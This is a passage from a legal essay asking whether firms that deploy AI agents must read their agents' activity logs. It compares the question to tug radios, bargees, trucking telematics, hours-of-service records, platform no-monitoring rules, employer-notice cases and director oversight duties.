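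The decision required the owner to supply a working radio. Having one aboard was not enough, since both tugs carried radios that belonged to their masters, and Hand noted that the owner had neither supplied nor supervised them. But he did not require the owner to listen to the forecasts itself, check each day that its masters had listened, or follow the voyage from shore. The receiver could not have helped the owner supervise the crew, because it only picked up broadcasts and could not send information back to shore.

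An AI agent's log carries information the other way, from the agent to the firm. For the purchasing agent, a closer equivalent to the tug's radio would be a list of recalled products that the agent checks before it orders, or an alert to an employee who can cancel the order. A forecast is also a finished warning, a sentence or two long, that meteorologists have prepared. A log of 20,000 actions a day is more like the measurements they work from, because a person or software must still work out which entries are signs of trouble. *The T.J. Hooper* would support a duty to install a cheap and reliable warning system much more than a duty to read the log.

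### The Hand formula and the absent bargee

In 1947 Hand put the balance between risk and precaution into algebra, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose a radio costs a tug owner $60 a year, including repairs. Without one, the tug has a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing a barge and cargo worth $50,000 that a forecast would have saved. P × L is then $250, which is more than $60, so the owner should provide the radio. Now suppose the owner could also pay someone $2,000 a year to listen day and night for unscheduled warnings. Even if this removed a further 1 in 200 chance of the same loss, it would save only $250 a year on average, so the owner would not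 have to do so under the formula. The second calculation counts only the additional risk the listener would remove, because the radio has already dealt with the rest.

*Carroll Towing* is closer to a monitoring case than *The T.J. Hooper*. In January 1944 a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster readjusted the mooring lines of several barges in New York Harbor. Soon afterwards six barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Her bargee, the man employed to look after her, had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose.

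The court held that the barge's owner should have had a bargee aboard, and made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking. It did not reduce the owner's claim for the collision damage, because Hand saw no reason to think that the men handling the lines would have listened to a bargee's protest. The bargee's absence therefore counted against the owner only for the sinking, when someone aboard could have summoned effective help. An unread log would raise the same question of causation, which is whether someone reading it could have prevented the harm.

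Hand also kept the duty narrow. Barges were constantly moving in and out of that part of the harbour, the January days were short, and wartime haste made careless work likely. In those conditions, he required a bargee to be aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night, when custom might decide the matter, and said that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The burden of watching included confining the bargee as well as paying him.

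This is better authority for a duty to monitor AI agents than the radio case, because the missing precaution was a person paying attention. But it supports a duty to pay attention only at especially dangerous times and places. For the purchasing firm, that might mean having an employee on hand while the agent places unusually large orders, or in the first days after the firm gives it new permissions.

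### Durable and nondurable precautions

Mark Grady, an American law professor, draws a distinction that helps separate the radio from the bargee. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady 2019) calls a precaution durable if a person buys it once, or rarely, and it gives protection for a long time, as fences, fire escapes and life jackets do. A nondurable precaution is one that people must keep repeating, such as checking the fence for holes. Grady compares durable precautions to capital and nondurable ones to labour. The two usually work together, since a fire escape is little use if its last section has rusted in place because nobody checked it.

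Grady also separates a plan for taking precautions from a lapse in carrying it out. A surgeon who never counts sponges has a bad plan, and a court can use the Hand formula to show that. A surgeon who always counts them but miscounts once has made what he calls a compliance error. It is much harder to tell whether that error shows too little care, because even a careful person will sometimes fail at a task performed thousands of times. Courts nevertheless let juries impose liability for such errors, including some that would have cost more to prevent than the harm they were likely to cause.

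In 1988 Grady used the distinction to explain why safer technology can lead to more negligence claims. De Mot and Depoorter (2010), in *Technology & Torts*, model his theory formally and use dialysis as an example. The machine lasts for years, but at every session someone must connect the patient properly, test the equipment and watch the patient's progress. Dialysis lets hospitals treat kidney failure, which used to kill patients, but each session creates chances for mistakes that didn't exist before the treatment did.

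Their model includes a nurse who has to check a machine 500 times. Training that costs $5,000 lets the nurse remember 99 per cent of the checks, and training that costs $25,000 makes the nurse's memory perfect. Each check costs $100, and each missed check has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm. With the cheaper training, the expected total is $64,500:

- $5,000 for training
- $49,500 for 495 checks
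- $10,000 of expected harm from five missed checks

With perfect memory the total is $75,000, so accepting five missed checks makes sense. But in the model the nurse is liable whenever one of those five causes harm. De Mot and Depoorter call this "pockets of strict liability" within negligence law.

Logging an AI agent is a durable precaution. The purchasing firm sets it up once, pays for storage, and gets a record of every later action. Monitoring is nondurable, because reading Monday's log does not check Tuesday's orders. If a court held that the firm needed a plan for reading the log, the firm could adopt a good plan and still be liable whenever an employee missed an important alert. The log would make the lapse easy to prove, since it could show when the warning appeared and that nobody responded. Kolt doubts that monitoring, a standard way of controlling human agents, will work well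 for AI agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale. This suggests that such lapses would be common if people had to read the logs.

Grady's theory predicts that if the firm had a duty to read the log, that duty would sound like reasonable care but in practice come close to liability for every missed warning. The theory does not establish that the firm has such a duty.

The main objection to Grady's account is that new devices can also take over tasks that people used to repeat. He mentions a sensor that checks a car's blind spot, and De Mot and Depoorter expect awards to rise when technology fails to replace repeated precautions with durable ones. The purchasing agent's spending limit replaces some human attention, and so does software that reads the log, although a person may still have to deal with its alerts. De Mot and Depoorter add that safer technology may leave injuries too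 small to be worth a lawsuit, so it could increase or reduce litigation overall.

Grady's later work also makes lapses look less dangerous for defendants. He collects appeals in which courts let juries excuse drivers who had run into the car ahead, surgeons who had left sponges in patients and pharmacists who had dispensed the wrong drug. These cases show that American juries are allowed to forgive a lapse, but not how often they do, so a deployer could not count on forgiveness. In *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, Cooter and Porat object to the law that makes people liable for reasonable lapses. They argue that reasonable people lapse from time to time, so a lapse is not necessarily negligence, and that this liability distorts incentives to take care.

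### The duty to keep a radio watch

Well before the *Hooper* sailed, Congress had faced the problem that a ship could carry a radio with no one listening to it. A 1910 law required many passenger ships to carry radio equipment and an operator. But as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wireless Ship Act of 1910* explains, the law did not address how one operator could listen at all times. A 1912 government report, reproduced on the website Early Radio History, says officials soon saw the danger of an emergency while the operator was asleep. The stranding of the steamship *Prinz Joachim* in November 1911 increased support for a constant watch, and a bill to require two operators on large passenger ships reached the Senate that December.

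The *Titanic* sank four months later. The operator of a nearby ship, the *Californian*, had gone to bed before the first distress call. In July 1912 the U.S. Congress required ships under the radio law to have at least two operators, with one "on duty at all times while the vessel is being navigated". A master who wilfully failed to enforce the watches at sea faced a $100 penalty. The disaster helped the law pass, but the proposal came from experience with equipment that was left unattended for part of the day.

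This law did not cover the *Hooper* or the *Montrose*. According to RCA Review (1938), it applied to steamers that carried, or were licensed to carry, at least 50 people between ports 200 miles or more apart. Hand put it aside for another reason, saying that it required a transmitter to call for help, not a receiver to get news. But the equipment had to both transmit and receive, and the watch existed so that someone would hear other ships' calls. Still, listening for distress calls is different from picking up two scheduled forecasts a day, and neither Hand nor Coxe suggested that a tug needed a second operator.

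Legislation was a suitable way to require a constant radio watch because Congress could decide in advance which ships were large enough to justify the extra wages, and could punish a master before anyone drowned. *Carroll Towing* shows that a court can also require someone to keep watch, but Judge Hand did so only after a loss, and only for the conditions in one harbour. A deployer reading that decision would have to guess which hours and tasks a court would later consider dangerous enough to require monitoring.

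Later American law let a machine do some of the listening. Under the U.S. Code (2017), a ship with a radiotelegraph auto alarm had to keep it running in the open sea whenever the radio officer was off watch. A durable device took over a repeated task, as Grady's critics would expect, but the crew still had to respond when the alarm sounded.

A 1971 law on radio contact between ships again relied on people to listen. The current version in the U.S. Code requires the person in charge of the vessel, or whoever that person has chosen to pilot it, to keep a listening watch on a set frequency. Federal regulations in the eCFR add that the listener must, when necessary, transmit and confirm the vessel's intentions. Both duties fall on the person directing the ship, who can change course after hearing a warning, and neither requires the owner to listen from shore.

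## Fleet telematics and what an employer is taken to know

Unlike a tug's radio, the equipment in a modern truck fleet sends the owner reports on the driver, which a manager can read at once, later or never. This is the older technology most like an AI agent's log. US regulators require trucking companies to check their drivers' working hours against such records. In lawsuits over crashes, courts have asked mainly what the employer knew about the driver, and an unread report has often mattered less than lawyers for injured people suggest.

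### What the systems record and for how long

A telematics system links a device in the vehicle to a central database. Haling (2026), in *Telematics, AI, and the new driver-data frontier*, a guide for lawyers who sue trucking companies, explains that the device usually reports position, speed and heading, often every few seconds, and records hard braking, sharp cornering and impacts. A connection to the vehicle's electronics adds brake use and whether the driver wore a seat belt. Many vehicles also carry a camera facing the road and another facing the driver. Software checks the video for distracted driving, tailgating or rolling through stop signs, and can alert a safety manager, who may coach or discipline the driver, or do nothing.

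These records last for very different periods.

| Record | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and engine data | A period the fleet chooses in its contract with the vendor |
| Continuous video stored in the vehicle | Days to a few weeks, until new footage overwrites it |
| Short clips around a hard brake or other event | Depends on the fleet's retention policy |
| Automatic alerts, and the log of who reviewed each one and what they did | Typically longer than the video |
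| Driver scores and coaching records | Typically as long as the driver's employment |
| Records of driving hours | At least six months, under federal rules |

A company may therefore have lost the video of a driver looking at his phone but still have the entry showing which manager dismissed the alert and when.

Employers also decide what counts as an event. Chaloupka (2026) gives the example of speeding in *Discovery goals with truck driver behavior-monitoring systems*, another guide for plaintiffs' lawyers. One company might set the system to flag a driver who is 5 mph over the limit for ten seconds, and another only a driver who is 20 mph over for five minutes. Either can choose to receive an immediate notice, a monthly summary or no notice. A driver may therefore have a clean record because they drive carefully or because the threshold is high. The purchasing firm would make similar choices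 if it used software to flag its agent's unusual orders.

Chaloupka also uses these settings to show who controlled a driver. He writes that in one case a parent company denied employing a driver on its subsidiary's payroll, but the contract for the camera system and the way the company used it showed that the parent was directing how he drove. So a company that monitors drivers closely may find it harder to argue that someone else is responsible for them.

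### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what someone is aware of. A company has it through its people, and the law varies on how senior those people must be. A manager who opens an alert has actual knowledge of it. If nobody opens it, the company may still have constructive knowledge of what a careful reader would have found.

In a negligence case, however, a company has constructive knowledge of what is in its records only if the court decides that a reasonable employer would have looked at them and noticed the problem. This makes constructive knowledge an awkward argument for a duty to monitor, because a lawyer who says that the company should have known because it should have read its alerts has already assumed that duty.

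An employer's knowledge matters in four related claims. Negligent hiring means taking on an unfit employee, and negligent retention means keeping one. Negligent supervision means failing to oversee an employee properly. Negligent entrustment means giving a vehicle or other dangerous thing to someone unfit to use it. All four concern the employer's own fault, unlike vicarious liability. For negligent hiring, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama asked in *Tom Claussen v. PowerSecure, Inc* whether the employer knew, or "in the exercise of ordinary care should have known", that the driver was incompetent.

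Incompetence means more than an occasional mistake. The driver in that case had his licence suspended about twenty years before PowerSecure hired him, and the company had not found out. It had checked his last three years of driving, made him pass a road test and learned from his previous employer that he had caused no safety problems in 14 years. The judge ruled for the company on negligent hiring because a suspension that old did not show he was incompetent, even if the company should have discovered it. By that standard, one hard-braking alert would be very weak evidence of incompetence.

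A series of alerts is much more useful to an injured person. Suppose a delivery company's camera flags the same driver for looking at his phone on six days in March, and in April he looks at it again and hits a cyclist. The alerts help to show that he had a dangerous habit, which the cyclist's lawyer would once have had to prove with complaints and traffic tickets. Their dates show that the information reached the company before the crash. If nobody opened them, the lawyer can argue that the company had constructive knowledge, because a reasonable employer with a system designed to find such drivers would have noticed six alerts in a month.

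Now suppose the review log shows that the safety manager opened four of the alerts and closed them without speaking to the driver. The lawyer no longer needs to argue about what a reasonable employer would have read. Haling describes this as a change from "should have known" to "knew, in writing, with timestamps, and decided to do nothing". The cyclist must still prove that doing nothing was careless and that coaching the driver, or taking away his van, would have prevented the crash. If the manager had coached him, the company would have a better defence, though Chaloupka would ask whether the coaching was any good. He describes a carrier whose dispatchers coached drivers without being told whether it was a driver's first distracted-driving event or his tenth.

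### Why an admission of liability can make an alert irrelevant

California employers can often keep this evidence from the jury. In *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), a Supreme Court of California case, a car overtaking a truck hit it, spun over the central divider and struck Dawn Diaz's SUV. Diaz sued both drivers and the truck driver's employer, Sugar Transport, claiming that the company was vicariously liable and had itself been negligent in hiring and keeping him. The jury heard that he had been in two earlier accidents, one of them 16 days before this one, and that the only former employer to answer Sugar Transport's inquiries had given him a very negative evaluation. The jury assigned 45 per cent of the fault to the overtaking driver, 35 per cent to Sugar Transport and 20 per cent to the truck driver, and awarded more than $22.5 million.

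The court ordered a new trial. Sugar Transport had offered to admit vicarious liability for any negligence by its driver, and the court held that this offer barred the claims for negligent entrustment, hiring and retention. Those claims can succeed only if the employee drove negligently, and an employer that accepts vicarious liability already owes the employee's whole share of the damages. Assigning the employer a separate share for careless hiring would make it pay twice for the same negligent driving. The court also worried that jurors who heard about earlier accidents would assume the driver had been careless again. Most American states that had considered the point followed the same rule. The court left open claims that do not depend on the driver's negligence, such as a claim against an employer that supplies a defective vehicle.

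Six years later, *CRST, Inc. v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County*, a California Court of Appeal case, concerned punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. A CRST truck had hit a car in a construction area and seriously injured two people. CRST admitted vicarious liability and argued that this ended any inquiry into its own conduct. The court disagreed, reasoning that an employer indifferent to safety might otherwise find it cheaper to admit liability and pay compensation than to stop employing dangerous drivers. Evidence about what the employer knew therefore remained relevant to punitive damages.

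Punitive damages against an employer are hard to win. The California statute requires clear and convincing evidence of the employer's own misconduct, such as employing someone it knew to be unfit "with a conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". If the employer is a company, the person at fault must be an officer, a director or a "managing agent", meaning someone with substantial authority over corporate policy. The CRST driver's partner testified that he had told their fleet manager about tailgating and speeding in a construction zone. She denied it, but the court thought a jury could believe him and find that she had known and disregarded the danger. It still rejected punitive damages because, although she oversaw up to 100 drivers and could dismiss them for unsafe driving, she did not set company policy.

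Plaintiffs' lawyers take more from *CRST* than the court decided. The decision lets in evidence of the employer's misconduct, but it does not establish that the victim can also claim compensation for that misconduct. Haling writes that a negligent-entrustment claim can survive alongside a viable claim for punitive damages, and Advocate Magazine's *Dodging Diaz* advises lawyers to build a punitive claim for that purpose. But CRST had not asked the appeal court to dismiss the hiring and entrustment claims, and the court noted that the effect of *Diaz* on them was not before it. The court also explained that allegations supporting punitive damages attach to the vicarious claim and do not form a separate one.

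Haling answers the problem of the junior fleet manager by arguing that senior people choose the alert thresholds and decide what staff should do with severe alerts, so a fleet-wide practice of clearing them without action could count as corporate policy. This seems reasonable, and a review log covering hundreds of drivers would be good evidence for it. But he is advising lawyers on how to win a future case, and the one fleet manager in *CRST* was not enough.

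In California, then, an unread alert adds nothing to the compensation once the employer has admitted vicarious liability. It is also weak support for punitive damages, because it is hard to argue that someone consciously disregarded an alert they never opened. The alert matters more if the employer denies that the driver was working for it, or if the crash happened in a state without this rule.

Deployers of AI agents might not be able to use the *Diaz* rule. It requires an employer to accept responsibility for an employee's negligence, and the law is unlikely to treat an AI agent as a wrongdoer. The purchasing firm therefore could not keep its unread alerts out of a case by accepting responsibility for someone else's fault, and those alerts could count for more against it than unread alerts do against a trucking company.

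### Cases about tracking data that employers did not use

In *Alexandra Cushing, et al v. Casella Construction, Inc., et al*, a Vermont Superior Court case, a family argued almost directly for a monitoring duty. In March 2022, a Casella truck killed Lyudmila Cushing, who had driven past a stop sign without fully stopping. Her family alleged that the truck was going 58 mph in a 50 mph zone and argued that Casella should have monitored its drivers' speed in real time, because equipment for doing so had been on sale for years. They relied on a federal rule that forbids carriers from scheduling or permitting runs that drivers can finish on time only by speeding.

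In December 2025 the judge ruled for Casella on this point, finding that even if the federal rule created a duty of care, its plain language did not require any device for monitoring speed. The judge also found that the family had offered no evidence that Casella had supervised the driver carelessly. The driver had decades of experience and no previous accidents in a commercial vehicle. The judge let the claim over the driver's own negligence continue, so Casella could still have to pay if the driver was speeding and this contributed to the death.

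One trial judge's ruling on a thin record does not settle much. The family showed that the equipment existed, but not that careful fleets used it or that it would have changed how the driver behaved on the road. The court in *The T.J. Hooper* had that kind of evidence about radios. The complaint in the Vermont case was also that Casella had not collected the information, so the case did not involve alerts that the company already had.

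The *CRST* plaintiffs alleged that the truck's system had reported a speed of 99 mph four days before the crash and that two of the company's employees had done nothing about it. The entry did read "MPH 99", but according to CRST this was the average speed the truck would have needed to deliver its load on time, and 99 was a default code for a load that would be late. The trucks also had devices that cut power above 65 mph. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the court refused to treat the entry as a sign of unsafe driving. After an accident, an odd log entry can be mistaken for a warning that the employer missed.

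Two Texas cases show how much an employer's liability can depend on what it actually knew. Chestney (2019), a federal magistrate judge's recommendation in *Alpizar v. John Christner Trucking, LLC*, contrasts that case with the earlier *Rayner v. Dillon*. In *Rayner*, auditors had found 48 breaches of the limits on driving hours and accused the company of falsifying its records. The company admitted that it had never disciplined the driver, the second-worst offender in its fleet. A Texas appeal court upheld a finding that the company knew of the extreme risk of letting him continue. In *Alpizar*, phone records showed a driver making ten calls in the ten minutes around a crash, although he said he was reporting it. Chestney found no evidence that his employer knew of any dangerous phone use, and recommended judgment for the employer on gross negligence. She recommended the same on the ordinary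 claims about training and supervision, because the employer had accepted vicarious liability and Texas has a rule like California's.

None of these courts held an employer negligent simply for failing to read tracking data it already had, but none ruled that out. Chaloupka contends that cameras and alerts are just better tools for the supervision employers already owe, while companies reply that using these tools goes beyond what the law requires. A court could accept Chaloupka's view under ordinary negligence principles, but it would need evidence about costs and benefits and about what other fleets do.

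### Drivers' hours and the records that carriers already held

Regulators have been much stricter about tired drivers. Federal rules limit how long truck drivers may drive and require them to log their hours. A driver can falsify a paper log, so carriers must also keep supporting documents, such as fuel and toll receipts. A toll receipt normally shows the date and time, so it is a crude record of where a truck was at that time.

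Darrell Andrews Trucking received an envelope of receipts from each driver after a trip, took out the toll receipts and filed everyone's together, so nobody could then match a receipt to a driver. The company argued that it did not have to keep toll receipts because it never used them to check drivers' logs. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration replied that the record-keeping rule covered any document that *could* be used for checking. Garland (2002), in *Darrell Andrews Trucking, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, accepted that reading for a federal appeal court, and also accepted that carriers must keep the receipts in a usable form. He cited an earlier decision in which the agency had pointed out that if the rule covered only the documents carriers used, they could avoid it just by saying that they did not use them.

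Andrews was not alone in this. In *A.D. Transport Express* (reproduced by FindLaw), an investigator found large white envelopes holding hundreds of toll receipts, very few of which anyone could trace to a truck or driver. The agency called this the "salad shooter" approach.

Garland was deciding whether the agency had read its own regulation reasonably, and he sent one issue back because the agency had not addressed it. The case also concerned a duty to keep records, which did not extend to records a carrier never received. The agency had earlier excused a company from keeping self-employed drivers' toll receipts because the company did not reimburse their tolls and so had no reason to collect the receipts. Such a rule gives carriers some reason to collect fewer records.

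Other rules require carriers to check the logs. Under FMCSA's official guidance in *Hours of Service Maximum Driving Time* (2020), a carrier is liable for hours violations if it "had or should have had the means" to detect them, whether or not it knew. Carriers may not permit violations, and FMCSA treats a carrier as permitting them if it lacks management systems that effectively prevent them. Under FMCSA's *liability for false records* (2020), a carrier that accepts a false log is liable for its own conduct as well as the driver's. FMCSA said in a proposed rule, *Hours of Service of Drivers; Supporting Documents* (2004), that carriers already had a duty to verify their drivers' hours. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking quoted an agency notice that carriers must "systematically and effectively monitor" those hours, using records that included reports from on-board computers.

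The most far-reaching provision is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enforcement proceedings under part 395*. When the agency brings a case over driving hours, a carrier is taken to know the contents of any document that it holds, or could obtain, and could use to check compliance. If a driver logs eight hours of sleep but a toll receipt in the carrier's files puts the truck on a motorway during those hours, the carrier is taken to know about the receipt even if it has never opened the file. The agency does not have to prove that a reasonable carrier would have read it, which avoids the circular argument about constructive knowledge in negligence cases.

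This is a strong but limited precedent for a duty to read records. It applies when the government enforces one set of rules, and it does not by itself make a carrier liable to someone hurt in a crash. The drafters also stated explicitly that an unread document counts as known, which would have been unnecessary if the law already treated everything in a company's files as known to the company.

The history also counts against premise 2, that technology comes first and the law then requires more care. By the agency's account, carriers have had to keep supporting documents since 1982, when those documents were paper. Electronic logging came much later. FMCSA's *electronic on board recorders for hours of service compliance* (2010) set standards for recorders in trucks built from June 2012, but a federal appeal court struck the rule down in 2011 because the agency had not properly addressed the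 risk that carriers would use the devices to harass drivers. Congress ordered a new rule in 2012, and since December 2017 most drivers who must log their hours have had to use an electronic device that connects to the engine and automatically records driving time, distance and location. Carriers already had to check drivers' logs before this mandate, which made the logs harder to falsify and easier to check.

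### Whether monitoring prevents crashes

Under the Hand formula, the case for a duty to monitor depends on how much harm monitoring prevents. The electronic logging mandate tested recording on a national scale. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, compared small carriers, many of which had to install the devices because of the mandate, with large ones that had mostly adopted them already. Small carriers' drivers began to comply much better with the limits on hours, which the devices measure. But their accidents did not measurably fall, and they were caught more often for unsafe driving such as speeding. Drivers who could no longer stretch their hours probably tried to cover the same distance in less time.

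In *Evaluation of an In-Vehicle Monitoring System*, Bell and colleagues (2017) compared recording with coaching more directly. They fitted monitoring systems to 315 vehicles at two American companies and followed them for about two years. In the control group, the system recorded risky manoeuvres but gave drivers no feedback. Other drivers saw a warning light in the cab when they braked or swerved too hard. In a later period, supervisors also showed those drivers videos of their risky driving and coached them.

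The warning lights alone did not clearly improve driving more than recording without feedback did. With coaching added, the odds of risky driving fell to about half of what the control group's trend would have predicted, and were about 40 per cent lower than with the lights alone. The study measured risky driving, which is much more common than crashes, so we cannot tell from it how many crashes the coaching prevented. An older trial, Wouters and Bos's *Traffic Accident Reduction by Monitoring Driver Behaviour with In-Car Data Recorders* (2000), counted accidents. It compared vehicles with recorders to similar vehicles without them and estimated a reduction of about 20 per cent, but it could not separate the effect of the recorder from the effect of any feedback drivers received.

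The best evidence therefore favours having a supervisor act on the record over just keeping one. Supervision also raises the burden in the Hand formula, since the employer must pay for the supervisor's time as well as the device. The figures do not carry over directly to AI agents, because a driver can change his own habits after a supervisor talks to him, whereas a deployer that finds a problem in an agent's log has to change the agent's instructions or permissions.

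## When access to records does and does not oblige anyone to read them

Federal rules treat a trucking company as knowing what is in its own files, but few other rules go that far. In several fields, lawmakers and judges have accepted that a company could examine its records but declined to require it to. Their decisions test premise 4, that deployers must observe their agents because they can.

Suppose a shopkeeper's security camera also happens to cover the house next door. There are four possible grounds for saying that the shopkeeper should watch the picture for burglars:

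- **Mere ability:** the camera shows the house, and watching would be easy.
- **Notice:** a passer-by comes in and says that a man is climbing through the neighbour's window.
- **Undertaking:** the shopkeeper promised to watch the house while the neighbour was away.
- **Creating the risk:** the shopkeeper put up scaffolding that lets a burglar reach the neighbour's upstairs window.

The common law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, so the shopkeeper would not have to watch just because they could, and might not have to act even after hearing the passer-by's news.

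### Rules against general monitoring

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 offers internet companies a safe harbour, which protects those that qualify from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. Under section 512(m) of the US copyright statute, which Congress headed "Protection of privacy", a company can qualify without monitoring its service or looking for infringement. But a company that hosts users' files must promptly remove infringing material once it knows of it, or knows of facts that make the infringement obvious. Congress took the same approach to child sexual abuse material. Online providers must report the material they know about, but the reporting statute expressly does not require them to monitor their users or search for it.

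The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 is more categorical. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general obligation on internet providers, social networks and other intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store. Courts can still order a company to deal with particular content. A host that learns of illegal content must act promptly or lose its protection from liability, and one that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must tell the authorities. Under another article, a company does not lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal material, so it has one less reason not to look.

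Lawmakers did not base these rules on monitoring being impossible. YouTube has automatically compared uploads with copyright owners' files since 2007. The EU's Court of Justice gave other reasons in 2011, when it applied an earlier version of article 8 to a request from SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers. SABAM wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for unlicensed music. The court refused because the provider would have had to run a complicated and permanent system at its own expense, analyse what every customer sent, and risk blocking lawful material by mistake.

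Two of those three reasons concern the customers, who have a right to send each other messages without a company inspecting them. The rules are therefore good evidence that the ability to monitor does not alone justify a duty to do so when the records contain other people's communications. They are weaker evidence about a company deciding whether to examine its own operations.

### Cox and the known infringers

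In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the internet provider Cox did not need to look for infringement, because a firm hired by Sony and other music companies had already found it. The firm, MarkMonitor, used software to trace illegal copying to particular internet addresses and sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. Cox, which has some six million subscribers, sent warnings, suspended some accounts and could close an account after 13 notices. But it closed only 32 accounts for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

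All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable on this basis only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it is not enough. Sony argued that the safe harbour would be pointless if providers were not liable for serving known infringers, but Thomas replied that Congress had created a defence, not a new liability.

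Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. She warned that a provider could now sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who admitted that a more scrupulous company had cut him off for years of piracy. In her view, Congress designed the safe harbour to give providers a reason to take sensible steps against infringement, and the majority had removed that reason.

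*Cox* only weakly supports the argument that deployers have no duty to act even when they know of harm. The court decided when one party must pay for another's copyright infringement, under a statute that does not mention such liability, and it did not discuss negligence. Thomas also noted that Cox could not tell who in a household or coffee shop was using a connection, and could not directly control what that person did with it. The purchasing firm, by contrast, knows which agent placed an order, and it wrote the agent's instructions.

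Copyright law has a separate rule of vicarious liability for a defendant that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. An appeal court had already cleared Cox on that claim, finding that Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. A deployer usually profits from its agent's work and can supervise the agent, so it resembles the defendants this rule is meant to cover more than Cox did.

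### When an employer has been warned

New Jersey's courts have twice considered employers who could have seen what their staff were doing online. In 1995 several male pilots at Continental Airlines posted insulting messages about a colleague, Tammy Blakey, on an electronic forum that CompuServe, an outside company, provided for the airline's crews. Blakey was suing Continental for sex discrimination at the time, and said she had sent copies of the messages to its lawyers as early as March of that year.

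New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Blakey v. Continental Airlines, Inc.* (2000) that employers have no duty to monitor their employees' private communications, because this would raise "grave privacy concerns". But an employer that knows, or has reason to know, of a pattern of harassment connected with the workplace must take effective steps to stop it. The court sent the case back to decide whether the pilots' online forum was closely enough connected with Continental's workplace.

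The New Jersey Appellate Division's *Jane Doe v. XYC Corporation* (2005) involved an accountant who visited pornographic sites on his office computer. In 1998 or 1999, network staff noticed this in the company's logs and told him to stop. In early 2000 the accountant's supervisor asked an administrator to check the logs, and the administrator reviewed a day or two of them and reported that the visits were continuing. A director then told the administrator never to open an employee's logs again. Some managers had received a policy that forbade monitoring or reporting colleagues' internet use and said violators could be dismissed.

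Colleagues went on complaining. In March 2001 the supervisor printed a list of sites from the accountant's computer, and the name of one suggested that it involved minors. The supervisor told the accountant to stop, and he appeared to stop. In early June the supervisor saw that the accountant had started again but told no one. On 15 June the accountant used the computer to send three photographs of his ten-year-old stepdaughter, which he had taken secretly, to a child pornography site.

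The girl's mother sued the company. The trial judge relied partly on *Blakey* and ruled that the company had no duty to monitor its employees' internet use. The appeals court reversed. It first asked whether the company had the ability and the right to monitor the accountant, and whether it knew or should have known what he was doing. It then asked whether the company had a duty to act.

The daily logs made it easy to prove that the company could monitor the accountant's internet use, since they listed every site that staff had visited. The company also had the right to look, because its written policy reserved the right to inspect email and limited internet use to business, and the accountant worked in an open cubicle. Its duty arose from earlier staff reports, which obliged it to investigate, tell the authorities what it found, and stop him. The court sent the case back because the mother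 still had to show that the accountant had harmed her daughter by sending the photographs.

Neither court required an employer to read everything, but *Doe* shows that notice can create a duty to read as well as a duty to act. Once the company had been warned, it had to open logs it had chosen not to read, though only one man's logs and for a particular reason. Similarly, the purchasing firm would have to look at its agent's log if a supplier emailed to ask why it had received the same order four times.

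Notice was enough in *Doe* because the company was also the accountant's employer. The court applied a section of the Restatement (Second) of Torts that requires an employer to take reasonable care to control an employee, even outside the scope of the job, if the employee is using the employer's property and the employer knows that it can and should control him. A stranger who had seen the same list of sites would not have owed that duty.

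The law firm Littler criticised the decision because even a minimal check, such as glancing at the web addresses in a log, could put an employer on notice. It also objected that the court had relied almost entirely on the accountant's viewing of adult pornography, which was lawful. Both concerns are fair, and the first might lead a company to decide that it was safer never to open its logs. But the employer in *Doe* could not have avoided notice just by ignoring its logs, because the accountant's colleagues saw him hiding his screen and told their managers.

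### What directors must arrange to hear

Company directors can have a duty to set up a system for receiving information before anyone warns them of a problem. In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors did not have to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. The state's Court of Chancery took a stricter view in 1996, in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after an investigation into its payments to doctors. The judge approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has an adequate system for reporting information to them.

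The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this rule in 2006. Directors breach their duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to oversee it, for example by ignoring signs of serious wrongdoing. In 2019 the court applied the rule to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, but according to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. The court let the shareholders' suit continue.

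The *Caremark* rule comes closest to requiring people to look before they have any warning, but it requires little of them. Directors can rely on summaries and are liable only if they act in bad faith, which shareholders rarely prove. They owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so the visitor who burned a hand on the cleaning fluid could not sue under it. The duty arises because directors accepted the job of overseeing the company, not because they can see its files.

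If a company's main business depends on AI agents, the rule could require its board to set up a way to hear about serious failures, but it would not require any director to read a log.

### Cameras that nobody watches

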